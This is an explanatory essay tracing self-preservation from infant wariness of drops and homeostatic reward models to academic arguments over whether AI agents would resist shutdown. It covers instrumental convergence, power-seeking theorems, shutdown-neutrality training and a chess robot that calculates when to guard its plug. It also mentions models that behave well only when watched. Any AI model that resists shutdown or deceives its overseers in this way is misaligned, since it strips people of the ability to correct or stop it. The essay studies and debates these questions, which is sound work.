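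Studies find little or no relation between how often babies have fallen and whether they avoid drops. Poor depth perception doesn't explain why some babies fail to avoid them either. Six-month-olds who cannot crawl reach out to brace themselves when someone lowers them towards the shallow side but not the deep side, so they can see the difference, yet they land happily on either.

Anderson and colleagues favour an explanation based on balance. As a baby moves forward, the floor and walls stream past at the edges of its vision. Babies who move themselves around learn to use this flow to stay steady. At the brink of a drop the nearest surfaces are suddenly far away, so most of the flow disappears, while the inner ear and muscles still signal movement. The mismatch is unpleasant, perhaps because it feels like losing one's balance.

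The researchers tested this in a small room with walls that slide while the baby sits still. The more a baby swayed when the walls moved, the more likely it was to avoid the deep side of the cliff. Practice in the cart raised wariness only to the extent that it also made babies sway more. In early results from another experiment, experienced crawlers were more willing to cross the deep side between boldly patterned walls, which restore some of the missing flow. On this account, babies can become wary without learning anything about falling, because they learn to rely on a source of information and react badly when they lose it.

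Adolph, Kretch and LoBue (2014), in *Fear of Heights in Infants?*, dispute that babies are afraid of heights. They argue that researchers have confused avoidance with fear, and that babies refuse a drop because they perceive that their bodies cannot manage it. Some of the evidence comes from an experiment with real drops, described by Medical Xpress (2012). Experienced crawlers refused drops too big for them, but babies who had just begun to walk stepped over the edge of a 90-centimetre cliff. Experienced walkers did not try to walk down risky drops but often went down backwards or on their bottoms, which would be odd if they were frightened of the edge. The Psychologist reports that toddlers in this research were about as averse to a short fall as to a long one, so they did not seem to consider how badly they might be hurt.

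The heart-rate results suggest that the deep side produces some kind of arousal, but a faster heartbeat does not have to mean fear. Both groups of researchers agree that experience of moving makes the difference. This learning can also be narrow. Most of the new walkers had presumably learned to avoid drops while crawling, but they had to learn again once they stood up. If they had a lasting aim of staying alive, or even of avoiding falls, it should have carried over from crawling to walking.

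Infants also take account of other people's reactions. In one experiment, 74% of 12-month-olds crossed an apparent 30-centimetre drop when their mothers looked happy, and none crossed when their mothers looked afraid. This suggests that a frightened face can stop an infant at an edge it is unsure about, much as a frightened monkey can make another monkey avoid snakes. However, *Decisions at the Brink* notes several problems with interpreting the study, and babies begin to use their mothers' expressions too late for this to explain why they first become wary of drops.

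Other species may need less experience than humans to fear heights. *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* describes tests of male mice on a raised platform. The mice trembled more and explored the edge less as the researchers raised the platform, up to about 20 centimetres. In the dark, height did not affect their behaviour. If this fear is innate, as the paper concludes, mice inherit more of the response and humans learn more of it, though both avoid similar dangers.

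### What children understand about death

Babies avoid steep drops years before they understand death. Psychologists usually divide an adult understanding of death into several ideas. In a 1984 review, Mark Speece and Sandor Brent distinguished three: a dead body cannot come back to life, it can no longer do anything such as breathe or feel, and every living thing dies. Young children often think that death is like sleep, or that clever or lucky people can escape it. Speece and Brent concluded that most children in modern industrial societies come to understand all three ideas between the ages of five and seven.

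Teaching can help children understand death sooner. In 2003 Virginia Slaughter and Michelle Lyons taught preschool children how organs such as the heart and lungs keep a body alive, and the children's understanding of death improved. Slaughter and Maya Griffiths (2007) found that among children aged roughly four to eight, those with a more mature understanding of death were less afraid of it, even after allowing for age and general anxiety.

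A child doesn't need to understand death to avoid a stove, a snake or a staircase, because heat, a parent's alarm or a loss of balance is enough. Understanding death helps with dangers that give no such warning. Carbon monoxide has no smell and causes no pain at first, but someone who knows that it kills can install a detector without ever having been harmed by it.

### Reward as a return to normal

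Hunger, thirst and cold also work as signals for learning. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a mathematical account of how they could do so. The body has to keep variables such as temperature and blood sugar close to certain levels, called set points. Let *h*ᵢ be the current level of variable *i* and *s*ᵢ its set point. The animal's overall distance from where it should be is

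*D* = (Σ |*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|^*n*)^(1/*m*)

where the sum runs over all the variables, and *n* and *m* determine how steeply *D* rises as the body moves away from its set points. Keramati and Gutkin call *D* the drive, but it is a measure of the body's present needs and not a standing disposition to stay alive. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces *D*:

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

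In the simplest case there is one variable and *n* = *m* = 1, so *D* is the size of the gap. Suppose a lizard's set point is 37 °C and its body is at 35 °C. If it moves into the sun and warms by 1.5 °C, the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.5, so the reward is 1.5. If it moves into the shade and cools by 1 °C, the gap grows to 3 and the reward is −1. A lizard already at 37 °C would get −1.5 for the same move into the sun, because it would overheat.

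The lizard then learns from the difference between the reward it received and the reward it expected. If it expected 0 from the sun and corrects its estimate by 40% of the error each time, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.6. If it basks again when equally cold, the error is 0.9 and the estimate rises to 0.96. After a few more cold mornings, it will reliably head for the sun.

Other values of *n* and *m* make the model more realistic. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, *D* is the square of the gap. One unit of food is then worth 16 − 9 = 7 to an animal that is 4 units short, but only 4 − 1 = 3 to one that is 2 units short. Experiments with rats confirm that food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

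An animal that learns in this way to collect as much reward as possible will also keep its body as close as possible to its set points, provided that it values early rewards more than late ones. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on a reward one step later, γ² the weight two steps later, and so on. Each reward is the difference between two successive values of *D*, so most terms combine when they are added up:

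*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The animal cannot change *D*₀, its starting distance, so to maximize the left side it must make the later distances as small as possible. If γ were 1, only the first and last distances would matter, and the animal would have no reason to avoid nearly starving on the way.

### Avoiding a fatal state without ever visiting it

A body temperature above 45 °C is fatal, so no animal can learn to avoid it by trying it. Keramati and Gutkin show how an animal could learn to avoid it anyway. They simulated an agent that began 30 units from its set point, knew nothing, and could move one unit closer or further away at each step. At first it moved at random, so a long run in the wrong direction was unlikely: the chance of moving the same way *z* times in a row is 1/2^*z*. Each step away from the set point also brought a small punishment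 that made another such step less likely. In a million steps the agent never went more than 40 units from its set point. Among 100,000 agents that each took 1,500 steps, the furthest any went was 61 units.

The agents stayed away from extreme states because the punishment began long before they reached them. This works for dangers that approach gradually and the body measures, such as cold, thirst and hunger. In the simulation, each step was small and nothing could kill an agent suddenly, so the result doesn't extend to a snakebite or a fall.

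The method also depends on how accurately the body measures its needs. Keramati and Gutkin propose that an animal estimates the benefit of a meal from its taste and smell, because it usually can't wait for digestion to find out. This would explain why animals like saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. In an experiment they describe, thirsty animals learned to press a key that delivered water to their mouths but showed no interest in a key that delivered the same amount directly to their stomachs. The second key would have kept them alive just as well, but it did not produce the sensation that rewards drinking.

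Some innate rewards don't depend on a bodily shortage. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes experiments in which hungry rats explored a new space before eating, or crossed an electrified grid to reach one, and monkeys pressed a bar just to look out of a window. Young children explore almost from birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. These rewards make sense if natural selection favours any signal that leads animals to behave in ways that increase fitness, whether or not it measures a bodily need.

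### Simulations in which selection shapes the reward

Computer simulations can show how selection and learning work together. In *Interactions between learning and evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world of creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. One rated how good the creature's current situation was and stayed fixed for life. The other chose the creature's actions and changed whenever an action led to a better or worse rating.

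Ackley and Littman compared populations that could only evolve, only learn, or do both. Those that could do both survived best, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. A likely reason is that a useful rating is simpler than a useful set of actions. A creature that inherits the rating "food nearby is good" can learn to reach food in many situations, but without learning it would have to inherit the right movement for each one.

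In one population that lasted a very long time, selection first preserved genes that made the creatures rate plants as good. Later it preserved genes that made them approach plants from birth, and the ratings mattered less. Approaching plants, which each generation once had to learn, had become largely inherited.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, looked for the best reward signal in a simpler world, a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness went up by one at every step when it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward signals, each giving a value to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For each signal, agents learned by trial and error over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, with the food and water in different corners for different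 agents.

The obvious reward signal, which rewarded only the absence of hunger, did very badly. The best signal gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst by 0.04 even though thirst did not itself reduce fitness. Every signal that beat the best signal based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. But when the penalty was too large, agents spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

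Water helped agents in every version of this world, so building a dislike of thirst into the reward was useful. The location of the water differed between agents, so each had to learn it. An agent with the best reward soon walked back and forth between the two corners. It behaved as if it knew that water would help it eat, although the reward only made thirst unpleasant.

In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food. In one version the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps, which was half of the agent's life. The best reward signal made hunger slightly less unpleasant while a box was half open, so agents spent that time opening boxes for no benefit. When food appeared, they already knew how to get it.

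Singh and colleagues tested every reward signal on a list instead of simulating evolution, so their results show which signals selection would favour in these worlds, but not that selection would find them. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth* (2024) let rewards evolve as simulated agents were born and died. When food was too plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving. Rewards for less important foods were also less stable than those for normal food. This fits what biologists find in tame island lizards, whose escape responses weaken when those responses no longer affect which lizards survive.

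### Why death cannot teach the animal that dies

Suppose a ledge has good grass and loose rock, and each visit gives a goat food worth 1 but carries a 10% chance of a fatal fall. A goat that survives has had only good experiences there, so its estimate of the ledge's value moves towards 1 however dangerous the ledge is. If 100 goats each try to visit ten times, about 35 survive, and those 35 value the ledge more highly than when they started.

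Now suppose that the goat slips and hurts itself on one in three of the visits it survives, and that the pain counts as −5. Those visits are then worth an average of 1 − 5/3, or about −0.67, and most goats that survive the first few will stop going. They learn to avoid the deadly ledge only because it also causes pain, so learning would not save them if the rock gave way without warning.

Learning alone therefore leads an animal to avoid whatever its reward signals penalise. It will avoid death only if something that tends to come before death, such as pain, cold or another animal's alarm, is already unpleasant. Learning can add to these warnings. If the goat slips mostly after rain, wet rock may come to seem bad in itself. But in their later paper, Singh and colleagues point out that learned rewards weaken unless the animal sometimes meets them together with the original reward. If wet rock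 stopped leading to slips, the goat would probably lose its caution.

Natural selection can give animals an inborn warning, such as a dislike of loose ground under the hooves, even where every fall is fatal. Reinforcement learning in AI systems differs from both natural selection and animal learning because the training algorithm can adjust a model after an episode has ended.

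## Can a system avoid shutdown without any drive to survive?

A goat can't learn from a fall that kills it, but an agent that plans ahead can find a reason to avoid shutdown without ever having experienced it. If the agent has a goal and knows that it can't pursue that goal while it is off, it can work out that it should stay on. It doesn't need pain or inherited fear to reach that conclusion.

The usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, argues that such a robot would try to stop people from turning it off, because it plays no chess while it is off. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called tendencies like this "drives" because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. But the robot doesn't have a self-preservation drive in the way a gazelle does, since it would protect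 itself only so that it could keep playing chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012 and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His instrumental convergence thesis is that a few means, including survival and resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His orthogonality thesis is that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. If both are right, people can predict that a very capable AI system will try to stay on even if they don't know its final goal. In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

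### What the argument assumes

LeCun's reply about coffee, that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the cup, shows that the conclusion depends on the circumstances. The argument needs four assumptions:

1. The goal extends past the shutdown, so there is still something left to achieve.
2. The agent foresees the shutdown.
3. The agent can do something to make the shutdown less likely.
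4. Nothing else, such as a replacement, will achieve the goal as well.

A single inequality combines them. Let *p* be the chance of shutdown if the agent does nothing and *q* the chance if it resists. Let *V* be how much of its goal it expects to achieve if it keeps running, *W* how much it expects to happen anyway if it is off, and *c* what resisting costs, all in the same units. An agent that wants as much of its goal as possible should resist if

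(*p* − *q*)(*V* − *W*) > *c*

Suppose the chess robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if it doesn't. It estimates a 50% chance that its owners will unplug it. Guarding the plug would cut this to 10% but lose it five games. Guarding gains 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 games, far more than the five lost, so the robot should guard the plug. Now suppose the owners plan to install a newer robot that will win 990 games, and that the old robot wants chess victories no matter who wins them. Guarding the plug now gains only 0.4 × 10 = 4 games, fewer than the five lost, so the robot should let them unplug it.

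Some goals give an agent no reason to stay on. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible and might best achieve that goal by being off.

The inequality also assumes that the agent weighs outcomes consistently. Omohundro argued that capable systems will come to do so because inconsistency wastes resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever and never be better off. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney doubts arguments of this kind but adopts the assumption because it is standard in the field. A system with only a collection of separate habits might never work out that shutdown would interfere with anything.

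### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Bostrom's thesis leaves open how wide the "wide range" of goals is. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) answered this with a theorem about agents that follow the best possible policy for some reward function, a rule that assigns a reward to each state the agent can be in.

A small example shows how the theorem works. A robot on a porch can either press its off switch and stay off permanently, or go into a hall. From the hall it can enter the kitchen, the study or the garden, and it must stay in whichever it chooses. Each place has its own fixed reward per step, and so does being off. The robot is set up to maximize its average reward over a very long time, so the reward from its one step in the hall hardly matters. Its best policy is to end up in whichever of the four final states gives the highest reward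 per step.

There are 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states. Being off has the highest reward in six of them, because the other three rewards can go to the three rooms in six ways. In the other 18, or three-quarters, the best policy avoids shutdown. None of these reward functions rewards survival itself. The robot usually avoids shutdown because being off is only one of the four final states.

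Turner and colleagues proved the general result by swapping rewards. If being off has the highest reward in some order, swapping its reward with the kitchen's gives the kitchen the highest reward, so the robot should stay on. Swapping with the study or the garden has the same effect, so each order in which shutdown is best corresponds to three in which it isn't. With 99 rooms, staying on would be best in 99% of orders. The theorem covers any reward function. Among all the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states, at least as many make it best to end up somewhere else as make it best to shut down.

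The result depends on the robot giving weight to later rewards. If it considered only its next step, it would compare the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the hall, and each would be higher in half of all possible orderings of the rewards. This is the first assumption again, since losing later steps gives a robot no reason to avoid shutdown if it ignores those steps.

Turner and colleagues describe staying on as a way of seeking power, which they define as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s*,

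power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent can collect from *s* onwards, and γ is the weight on a reward one step later. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three.

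The paper also applies the theorem to Pac-Man. If the maze and the ghosts stay the same but the scoring rule varies, most rules make it best not to die straight away, although few of them resemble the game's actual rule. Turner and colleagues offer this as a reply to anyone who, like Zador and LeCun, suspects that people project human instincts onto machines when they describe them as seeking power. In the theorem, the tendency to avoid dying comes from the layout of the environment.

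Real systems are rarely optimal and seldom see everything relevant in their surroundings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, some of them far from optimal. The extended result applies to procedures that are "retargetable", meaning that reassigning the rewards can redirect them from one outcome to others. If more reassignments lead away from shutdown than towards it, most versions of the procedure will avoid shutdown.

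### From possible goals to trained agents

Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and an agent may not learn the one they used in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines what an agent might learn instead. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Training can't distinguish between these functions, because the same actions are optimal under all of them in every situation the agent met.

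In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour would have scored equally well under a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that a trained agent reaches a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't return to any state it visited in training. Rewards in these new states had no effect on its behaviour in training, so swapping them produces another reward function compatible with training. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown, *r*(off), only once, but it can visit some other states repeatedly. Let *r* be the reward for each visit to one of those states and *N* the number of visits, with later visits counting for less. If γ is 0.9 and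 the agent can go there immediately and stay, *N* is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

If shutdown is the best choice, *r*(off) must be at least *N* × *r*, or ten times *r* in this case. Swapping the two rewards makes staying on worth *N* × *r*(off), far more than shutdown is now worth. If there are *n* such states, each function under which shutdown is best has *n* counterparts under which staying on is best. Staying on is therefore best under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the functions, or three-quarters when *n* is 3.

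Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown also depends on assuming that training picks a goal from the set at random. They would like others to relax this and other simplifying assumptions, including the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all.

### Are the possible goals equally likely?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues against Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks a reward function at random. Someone who finds another person's pet albino snake unattended could steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. Most people would walk away, though they have probably never been in this situation, because they have learned about theft and cruelty elsewhere. But if training picked at random, a reward function that favours walking away would be no more likely than an otherwise identical one that favours stealing.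 The chance of walking away would then be at most one half, and it would fall with each additional bad option. Thorstad points out that modern AI models don't behave like this. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will very probably not steal an albino one, and a model could learn to honour shutdown requests in the same way.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) shows that the count also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most reward functions would now favour going to Dreamland. Similarly, if the robot in the example could be off in ten different ways, each with its own reward, ten of the 13 final states would be off states, and the share of orders that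 favour staying on would drop from 75% to 3/13, or about 23%. The objection that a sensible agent would value all ten much the same also undermines the original count, which treats the agent's values as a random assignment of rewards to states.

These objections show that three-quarters is not an estimate of how likely a real system is to resist shutdown, but they don't show that the risk is small. CoinRun is a real case in which training left an important question open, although the agent was very simple. Thorstad accepts that current training may give models too little experience of shutdown requests. Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to choose good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage the wrong kind of power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that a system with the wrong goals might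 behave well in training only while it expects people to penalise bad behaviour, and that the resulting rewards would reinforce those goals. If so, a model's refusals to steal snakes in training would be weaker evidence about what it will do when it thinks nobody is checking.

### Does avoiding shutdown mean seeking power?

Thorstad also argues that Bostrom is too quick to infer what an agent will do from what would help it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system could likewise have many goals, and some of them could give it reasons not to resist shutdown, which would increase *c* in the inequality.

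Taking control away from people goes a step further than avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. Thorstad points out that power in their sense is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want that in order to save the whales. This is a good objection to arguments that AI will take over the world, but it doesn't refute the argument about shutdown, because an agent can disable a shutdown script without wanting to control anything else.

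Tarsney distinguishes cases where power is a contest from cases where it isn't. If a group of friends order pizza and all of them will go along with whatever anyone suggests, each has complete power over the toppings. When people want different things and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting their way only if the others can't stop it. Shutdown is a contest whenever an agent and its operator disagree about it, since the agent can guarantee that it stays on only if the operator can't turn it off. Resisting shutdown therefore takes some power away from a person, though perhaps only the power to switch off that agent.

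Whether they disagree may depend on how the operator asks. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, an agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it expects better results with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it expects better results that way. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out requests. His dog prefers to eat disgusting things off the pavement but will drop them when he tells it to. Someone who urgently asks an AI system to stop has also probably noticed a danger, so the request should lower the system's estimate of *V*, perhaps below *W*.

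The reply works only for agents that care about whatever worries the person. A chess robot, for example, learns little about its prospects at chess from its owner's anxiety. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train agents that always do what people want, or that reliably dislike tampering with the shutdown button. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe, just as his dog doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him.

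Some researchers try to remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown by making it neutral about how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, and to collect as many coins as they can in the time they have. Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful. In his example, an agent gets two steps, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect two coins, while the neutral agent takes the longer run only half the time. It would still skip the longer run half the time if that run offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which arises because the ability to benefit from more time makes an agent useful to people but also gives it a reason to stay on.

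### Random desires and Russian roulette

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants Bostrom that a superintelligent system's desires could be a random draw from all possible desires. On that assumption, a system facing a single choice between two acts, with no later choices, is equally likely to prefer either. If it had to resist or accept shutdown and could do nothing afterwards, it would be as likely to resist as to accept.

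A system with random desires is more likely to choose an act that leads to more choices. Suppose it can take one prize today and end the game, or wait and be offered a different prize each day. It will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to be the one it wants most. This is why the robot in the hall usually does better by staying on. But Gallow shows that a preference for more choices is not a preference for survival. Suppose the system can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if it survives. It will probably play, because playing leads to more choices.

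Gallow finds two other biases. When there are several options, the system is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. An act with many possible outcomes is less often the best, because its value is an average over those outcomes, whereas an act with a certain outcome might lead to something the system wants very much. This bias could make the system less likely to choose survival, because the future may be harder to predict with a new and disruptive agent in it. The system will also often prefer to keep its present desires, which might lead it to resist a shutdown meant to change them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues, however, that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

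Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains some truth but gives only weak support for expecting catastrophe. Most people would benefit from being billionaires, but few try to become one because of the effort and the risk of failure. Similarly, survival can be useful to an agent without being worth the effort and risk needed to secure it.

Tarsney gives the best reply, which doesn't depend on counting states. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can choose between. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and usually has others. Survival therefore can't be worse for the agent's goals, and it is better whenever some other action would serve them better than doing nothing. Tarsney proves that an agent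 with random goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept at least a small loss or risk to get it.

Tarsney's argument is compatible with the Russian roulette example. He compares being alive with being dead when everything else is equal, while the agent in Gallow's game has to risk death to get more choices. Tarsney admits that real options nearly always involve such trade-offs. He also assumes that an agent doesn't mind whether it is dead or merely doing nothing. He replies that even if the agent might mind, someone who knows nothing about its goals has no more reason to expect it to be averse to power than attracted to it, so the tendency should remain in a weaker form.

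Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the others equally likely. A second lets it raise any one to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one should take the first option, which guarantees success, rather than the second, which succeeds 5/6 of the time. An agent that wants just one of the outcomes should take the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither option gives more power in general, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about what the agent wants. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, since almost any goal would benefit from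 that.

### When the reason to stay on disappears

An agent that reasons its way to self-preservation can respond to dangers that neither selection nor learning has prepared it for. A gazelle runs from a looming shape, but a message that a company will cancel a server contract next month contains no such cue and causes no pain. An agent that understands the message can act on it weeks in advance, even if no system like it has ever faced a cancelled contract.

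The same reasoning should make the agent stop resisting when the facts change. It gains nothing by resisting if the task is complete, because *V* equals *W*, or if resistance can't succeed, because *p* equals *q*. If a successor will do the job better, *W* is greater than *V*, and the agent should help with its own replacement. In Google DeepMind's version of the shutdown test, the models stopped resisting when told that a more capable system would replace them, though clearer instructions had the same effect.

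However, an agent may find it hard to tell when it no longer has a reason to avoid shutdown. If resisting has no downside, even a tiny benefit is reason enough to resist, so an agent that is 99% sure it has finished its task might keep running to check. An agent might also accept replacement by a copy of itself but resist a successor with different goals, because it is protecting its goal rather than itself.

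## Is AI training more like evolution or like learning?

An agent can only reason that it should keep running if it already has a goal, and an AI system gets its goals, if it has any, from training. Researchers who want to predict those goals often compare training to either evolution or the learning an animal does during its life. The comparisons suggest different origins for a self-preservation drive. If training works like evolution, a drive to keep running would have to help a model get through training, as fear of lions helped gazelles reproduce. If it works like learning, the drive would have to come from the scores the model receives in training, as a child's caution around stoves comes from the pain of a burn.

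### The comparison with evolution

Natural selection favours variants that leave more copies of themselves, but most people don't care how many copies of their genes they leave. They want food, sex and company, and many of them use contraception. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses this contrast, treating evolution as an optimisation process that produced another one, the human brain, with goals of its own. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, could likewise produce a model whose goals differ from the score it was trained to improve.

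A critical essay, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, lays the reasoning out roughly like this:

1. Evolution is like the score that developers use to train a model.
2. Humans don't try to do well by evolution's score.
3. So AI systems won't try to do well by theirs.

The argument needs only a process that favours one thing and produces creatures that pursue another. The essay's objection, that evolution isn't a person and has no goals for humans to depart from, is true but doesn't refute this argument. The weak point is the first step, because AI training may differ from evolution in ways that matter.

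### The comparison with learning

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes instead compares evolution to the engineers who build a game-playing program, and the genome to the training code they write. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) A lifetime of learning corresponds to running that code, and an adult corresponds to the trained program.

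Byrnes breaks the evolution analogy into three claims: an outer process searches for an inner one, the outer process does most of the design work, and the inner process is then intelligent on its own. He expects at most two of these to hold for AGI. People designed every well-known learning algorithm, just as they designed aeroplanes instead of breeding them from random shapes. Automated search suits algorithms that are complicated but quick to run, such as an image classifier that can run thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm rests on fairly simple principles but can take weeks to run, so an automated search could test only a few.

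Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, criticises a prediction based on the evolution analogy. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in AI abilities, which some people expect because human abilities shot ahead much faster than evolution could have changed our genes. Pope explains the human leap as follows:

1. Brains learn far faster than evolution works. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one.
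2. In most animals, this learning dies with the animal.
3. Human culture passes some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 gets through, that is about 120,000 updates per generation, so culture moves roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution.
4. AI developers don't run a learner for billions of steps, delete it and then make one small change to its design. They have no comparable waste to eliminate, so they shouldn't expect a leap for the same reason.

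AI researchers have tried training on two levels, but with a far smaller difference in computation between them. Pope cites one method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer, and a later paper in which performance stayed about the same after almost all of the inner computation was removed.

Pope also denies that people's indifference to their genetic fitness shows how a trained system will behave in new circumstances. He regards a Stone Age hunter and a modern city dweller as the results of two separate training runs, rather than as one trained system moved to a new environment, because the city dweller has been learning in the modern world from birth. The AI equivalent would be two models trained on different data, and it would be no surprise if they behaved differently.

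### How far these objections reach

These are good reasons not to use evolution to forecast how fast AI will improve. But evolution can still serve as an example of a process whose products don't pursue what the process favours. Developers choose a model's architecture and training data, but gradient descent sets the weights and can therefore build mechanisms that nobody planned, as evolution did.

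Byrnes partly allowed for this, saying that the evolution analogy might work well for a search that finds a system which already knows a great deal and can go on learning by itself. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already work some things out from its prompt while its weights stayed fixed. Byrnes doubted that this ability would go far without further training, but he called this case the weakest link in that part of his argument.

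Even if AI training is more like learning than evolution, a model may not pursue what its score measures. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned from reward and still ignored the coin. Pope thinks human learning is much more informative about AI than evolution is, though he doesn't think it is especially informative.

### What genes can specify

One argument for the learning comparison is that a genome can hold little information. Byrnes notes that the human genome is under a gigabyte, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has over 100 trillion connections, which would hold about 12,500 gigabytes at one bit each. Genes can specify how a brain learns and some of what it finds rewarding, but almost none of what an adult knows. Byrnes later added that the number of connections is a poor measure of stored information, since a perfectly regular grid of them would store nothing,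 but he thinks the conclusion holds even under very cautious assumptions. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, an essay that disputes some of these ideas, guesses that thousands of lines of code could describe our inborn rewards, while an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, applies similar reasoning to the fear of death:

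1. People learn the concept of death, and no particular brain cells are reserved for it in advance.
2. Learned concepts can end up in different places in different brains. People who are blind from birth, for example, develop very different functional areas from sighted people.
3. To make people fear death directly, genes would have to specify a circuit that responds whenever someone thinks about death.
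4. Genes can't specify this if the location of the concept is unpredictable.

Genes can attach a reward to signals from the eyes because those nerves are in predictable places. On Turner's account, they can't do the same for an abstract concept such as death, so the fear of death must grow out of simpler inherited responses. He estimated a 4% chance that genes can directly specify responses to several such concepts, raised it to 8% after a discussion with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%. His account fits the evidence that infants avoid steep drops years before they understand death.

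Commenters on the essay proposed ways around the problem. One is that a simple inherited circuit could pick out roughly the right learned circuit early on and then hand over to it. The commenter's example is imprinting, in which a young bird learns whom to follow. Another is that genes regulated bodies long before brains evolved, so they could attach goals to internal signals such as hunger, which already carry a lot of information about the body's condition. The second proposal is compatible with Turner's main point, since hunger is much simpler to detect than the thought of starving to death.

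A third comment suggests that people inherit a tendency to pay extra attention to snake-like shapes, rather than a special fear of snakes, and that this attention makes them more likely to learn to fear those shapes. Cook and Mineka's results are some evidence that attention isn't the whole explanation, since their monkeys learned about flowers roughly as fast as about toy snakes when no fear was involved.

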